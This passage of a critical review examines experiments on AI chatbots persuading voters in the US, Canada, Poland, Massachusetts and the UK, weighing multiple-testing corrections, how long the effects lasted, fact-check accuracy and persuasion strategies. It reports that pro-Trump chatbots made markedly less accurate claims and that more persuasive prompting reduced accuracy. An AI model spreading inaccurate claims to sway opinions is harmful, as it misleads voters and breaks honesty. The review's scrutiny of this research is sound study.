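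The subject of a message matters at least as much as its form. Smithsonian magazine, citing the researchers, reports that a professional video advertisement about a policy issue typically has an effect of 4.5 points, more than the chatbots achieved on Harris and Trump by any of these measures.

### Too many tests?

A referee objected that the supplement contained more than 40 models of different outcomes. At the usual threshold of p < .05, a test has a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect where none exists, so a long series of tests will probably produce a few false positives. The referee said that the difference between policy and personality would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

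Lin and colleagues first replied that no correction for multiple tests was necessary, because the US experiment had two planned outcomes and people could obviously be expected to move towards the chatbot's candidate. In the next round they added q-values. A q-value estimates the share of false positives among results at least as strong as a given one. It is roughly the p-value multiplied by the estimated number of tests with no real effect, then divided by the number of tests with a p-value that low or lower.

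In an invented example, 50 of 100 tests have p-values of .035 or less, and the method estimates that 30 of the 100 have no real effect. Those 30 should produce about one false positive at this level, so the q-value is about 1 in 50, or .02. The older Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the referee had in mind, allows for the possibility that none of the 100 effects is real. The calculation then gives 3.5 expected false positives among the 50, or .07, and the result would not be significant.

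A q-value can be lower than the p-value it corrects. For the policy–personality difference, p is .035 and q is .022. The method is legitimate, but it makes a borderline result look better when many of the other results are strong, as they were in this experiment.

None of this threatens the main finding, because the difference of 2.88 points is more than six standard errors from zero and would survive any common correction for multiple tests. The referee also suggested that such a correction would shrink the effects, and the researchers rightly answered that it would change the strength of the evidence, not the size of the estimate.

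The policy–personality difference is less certain than the main difference. When the researchers excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check, the main difference rose slightly, to 2.98, while the advantage of policy fell from about 1.9 points to 1.6. The p-value for that advantage was then .066, above the usual .05 threshold, although its q-value was .035, below the threshold. The estimate changed little, and the evidence was already weak before the exclusion. The Canadian and Polish experiments cannot test the difference because everyone in them talked about policy.

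## What the follow-up survey, the fact-check and later experiments showed

Of the 2,306 participants, 1,936 (83.95%) answered the follow-up survey, on average 41 days after their conversation. People from all four groups returned at similar rates. Lin and colleagues conclude, using an indirect method, that slightly more than a third of the original effect remained by then. When they directly compared the two arms again, the remaining difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

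### How much of the effect lasted

The indirect method, which the researchers had preregistered, follows individuals. For each person they calculated how far the candidate preference score had moved from before the conversation to just after it (the immediate change), and from before the conversation to the follow-up survey (the later change). They then estimated this equation:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × score before the conversation

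The value of b would be 1 if people kept all of their immediate shift and 0 if they kept none. The estimate was 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44). The people who did not return might have kept less, so the researchers also calculated b assuming that all of them had gone back to their starting scores, which lowered it to 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33). Participants who could recall something about the conversation did not keep detectably more of their shift than those who could not.

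The direct comparison of the arms fits this poorly, especially on the vote question.

| Outcome | Difference between arms just after | Coefficient b | Difference between arms at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference | 2.88 | 0.34 | about 0.75 |
| Would vote for Harris | 3.06 | 0.50 | 2.97 |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.22 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

In the follow-up survey, 26% of the original difference in candidate preference remained (p > .1). The difference in votes for Harris hardly shrank (interval 0.44 to 5.50), while the difference in votes for Trump fell to about zero (−2.55 to 2.64). The coefficients had suggested that Trump's gains would last better. The intervals are too wide to show whose gains lasted, and the Harris result has a q-value of .050, right at the researchers' threshold.

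Lin and colleagues answer that the direct comparison had too little statistical power to reliably detect a real effect, because by the follow-up the effect had faded and the sample had shrunk. They simulated 400 scenarios in which part of an effect lasted. The direct comparison detected it in 41% and the regression in 85%.

Lin et al. also concede that the regression is correlational, since the experiment randomized which chatbot people talked to but not how much their views changed. They consider confounding very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two answers, leaving little time for anything else to change people's minds.

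A more serious problem is that people's answers vary randomly from one survey to the next. Suppose a Trump supporter who means 90 happens to click 84 the first time, then answers 90 after the conversation and again in October. Both changes are +6, so in the regression they look like a shift that lasted in full, although nobody persuaded this person of anything. If all the changes came from random variation like this and none from persuasion, b would be close to 0.5 even with the starting score in the equation, assuming the variation is equally large each time and small compared with the differences between people. The simulations could not reveal the problem because in them the conversation caused all of the immediate change.

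A coefficient of 0.34 is therefore poor evidence that persuasion lasted. The direct comparison is better evidence. Its best estimate is that about a quarter of the effect remained, but it doesn't rule out that none did. Vargiu and Nai cite the one-third figure against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile, but the figure is too weak as evidence to answer that criticism.

Evidence that such effects can last is stronger for policy issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The treatment groups talked with language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation,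 so fluctuations in people's answers should not produce an effect by themselves. Lin and Rand also worked on this study. Its findings make it more plausible that some of the effect in the presidential experiment lasted, although changes in opinion on a policy issue may last longer than changes in opinion on Harris and Trump in the last weeks of a campaign.

### How accurate the chatbots were

The researchers used another AI model, Perplexity's Sonar Huge, to check the chatbots' claims against the web. It scored 8,134 messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The pro-Trump AI's messages scored about 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris AI's.

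Most of that gap arose early in the conversations, when the pro-Trump AI tended to make its least accurate arguments. In an exploratory regression, its estimated accuracy score rose from about 53 in the opening messages to about 83 in the last ones, while the pro-Harris AI's rose from about 88 to about 92.

The AI used as the fact-checker could itself be wrong or politically biased. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. The AI's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the professionals' average, compared with 0.62 among the professionals themselves. This comparison favors the AI because an average of three people's ratings is more stable than one person's. The AI's correlation with individual fact-checkers averaged 0.69, still slightly higher than the correlation among the professionals.

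Given one article the professionals had rated true and one they had not, the AI scored the true one higher 97% of the time when the professionals were unanimous and 79% of the time when they disagreed. However, this test used Sonar Pro, a different Perplexity model from the one that scored the chatbots, and news articles are not much like a chatbot's case for a candidate.

In a second check, the researchers showed 80 of the chatbots' own statements, each with the AI's verdict, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. About 20 people rated each verdict, and for all 80 the average rating was on the side of agreement. The agreement was mild, with an overall mean of 4.37 on a six-point scale whose midpoint is 3.5. Raters could also see the AI's verdict, and it is easier to agree with a verdict than to reach it independently. The two checks make it unlikely that bias produced the whole gap, but the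 researchers go too far in writing that nobody can dismiss the gap as bias.

A low accuracy score can evidently mean that a message was one-sided rather than false. One message from the pro-Harris AI praised Harris for her transparency and respect for the law, and contrasted her with Trump. The fact-checking model gave it a score of 0, even though the model's explanation described the passage as subjective and its accuracy as difficult to assess. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee had asked whether anyone can fact-check a claim such as that Trump managed the pandemic effectively. The researchers replied that the chatbots' praise of character rested on factual claims, which was true of some of it.

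But praise of character cannot explain most of the gap. In the same regression, the pro-Trump AI's opening messages score about 31 points below the pro-Harris AI's in conversations about policy, which offer more to check, and about 38 points below in conversations about personal characteristics.

The accuracy gap also appeared in other models. Lin and colleagues took the opening texts of 400 participants and had 12 other models, including versions of Gemini, Grok and Llama, write a first reply to each. The pro-Trump replies scored about 49 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris replies. All 12 models were less accurate on average than the experiment's system, which could search the web. The same AI fact-checker scored these replies, so the test does not rule out bias in the checker as a cause of the gap.

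Vargiu and Nai write that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made "substantially more inaccurate" claims across countries. This describes the US well but not Canada, where the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate scored only about 2 points lower on accuracy with the standard instructions. The corresponding gap in Poland was about 6 points. In Massachusetts, where chatbots argued for or against legalising psychedelic drugs, accuracy did not differ detectably between the two sides, and the median score was 90.

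Inaccuracy does not seem to have helped the chatbots persuade. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers report no association between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness. They add that the pro-Trump AI was, if anything, less persuasive than the other, and that conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. But the topic and the participant's messages affected a conversation's accuracy and may also have affected persuasion, so only an experiment that varied accuracy at random could isolate its effect.

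### Whether facts did the persuading

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Lin and colleagues listed 27 strategies, such as storytelling, politeness, stirring up anger and citing evidence. They took the list from research on campaigns and from suggestions by OpenAI's o1 model. Two language models then rated how much each conversation used each strategy. The researchers used a lasso regression, which drops weak predictors by shrinking their coefficients to zero, to see which strategies were associated with larger shifts in preference.

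Supplying facts and responding to the person's own beliefs and concerns were among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because a curious participant who asks questions will draw more facts out of a chatbot and may be easier to persuade whatever the chatbot writes. One referee raised the same objection and asked for experiments that assigned strategies at random.

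In response, the researchers ran experiments in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) around those countries' 2025 national elections. They randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot with instructions much like those in the US experiment, and others to one told to avoid a particular strategy. The figures are differences in candidate preference between groups, on the same kind of 0-to-100 scale.

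| Instructions to the chatbot | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| No facts | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| No tailoring to the participant | – | 8.4 |

Removing facts reduced the difference by 5.9 points in Canada (interval 2.5 to 9.3) and by 7.7 in Poland (3.7 to 11.8). If people mostly dismissed unwelcome facts, as theories of motivated reasoning hold, removing them should have made the chatbots only slightly less persuasive. These results are better evidence against those theories than anything in the US experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to conversations with or without facts.

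The instruction to avoid facts also forbade rationality, critical thinking, counterevidence and any other appeal to reason, and one referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". A published chatbot reply from Canada, written for a supporter of Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate, compares him to a seasoned captain steering a ship and then to a skilled gardener, without giving reasons for either comparison. Chatbots given this instruction also anticipated fewer objections and did less to make people think. The experiments show that reasoned, factual argument persuades better than pleasant generalities, but they cannot isolate the effect of the facts themselves.

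Lin and colleagues write that in Poland, the chatbot arguing for Karol Nawrocki "actually caused" his own supporters to move 3.3 points towards his opponent when it avoided facts. But this is a before-to-after change among people who already favoured him, so regression to the mean could account for it instead.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether facts persuade. They randomly gave their models one of eight sets of instructions. The most persuasive set, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. No model was told to be vague, so the advantage of facts cannot come from deliberately weakening the alternative. Two techniques that researchers regard well, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", did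 worse than the basic instruction.

They also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is consistent with the US result, where accuracy and persuasiveness were unrelated. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may get more of them wrong and still persuade people because it makes so many.

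Tailoring mattered less than the US correlations had suggested. Removing it in Poland reduced the difference between arms by 1.6 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9, so a large benefit from tailoring remains possible there. A large benefit is much less plausible in the British experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the messages added an average of 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64) across several methods, and no more than one point with any single method.

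They found a clear benefit from dialogue, which Argyle and colleagues had looked for without success. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and the advantage was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. The conversations averaged nine minutes, longer than those of Argyle and colleagues. This may explain the different result, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

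### Why the effects were larger elsewhere

The presidential experiment had the smallest effects. The table below shows the approximate effect of one chatbot. In the first four rows, this is half the difference between arms.

| Experiment | Subject | Effect in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris or Trump, policy conversations | 1.9 |
| Canada, 2025 | National election | 5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Presidential election | 5 |
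| Massachusetts, 2024 | Legalising psychedelics, people without extreme views | 11 |
| UK, Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy issues, leading models | 9 to 12 |

The first row covers only policy conversations so that it can be compared with Canada and Poland, where the effects were about two and a half times as large. The choice of model probably does not explain the larger effects, since the researchers found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the models they tested in those two countries.

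The Massachusetts experiment is an especially useful comparison because it took place in the week before the same election. Its 501 participants discussed a ballot measure that would have legalised and regulated psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without extreme views, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose chatbot argued against it (interval 17.0 to 28.5). Chatbots could evidently persuade Americans in the autumn of 2024, so the small effect in the presidential experiment must have had more to do with the candidates or the way the experiment presented them.

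In Massachusetts, the researchers could also compare the persuasive chatbots with the neutral conversation about cats and dogs. Among 99 people who strongly opposed the measure, the chatbot arguing for it raised support by 14.8 points relative to the neutral conversation (6.0 to 23.7). Among 209 strong supporters, the chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). This comparison rules out regression to the mean, so the chatbots did persuade people who began firmly on the other side.

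Under Kalla and Broockman's account of campaigns, voters should move more on a ballot measure than in a presidential race. The researchers suggest in the *Peer Review File* that the number of parties may matter, in addition to voters' familiarity with Trump and the mixed message about voting. Voters in a multi-party system may move more easily because they can leave one candidate without switching to the opposing side.
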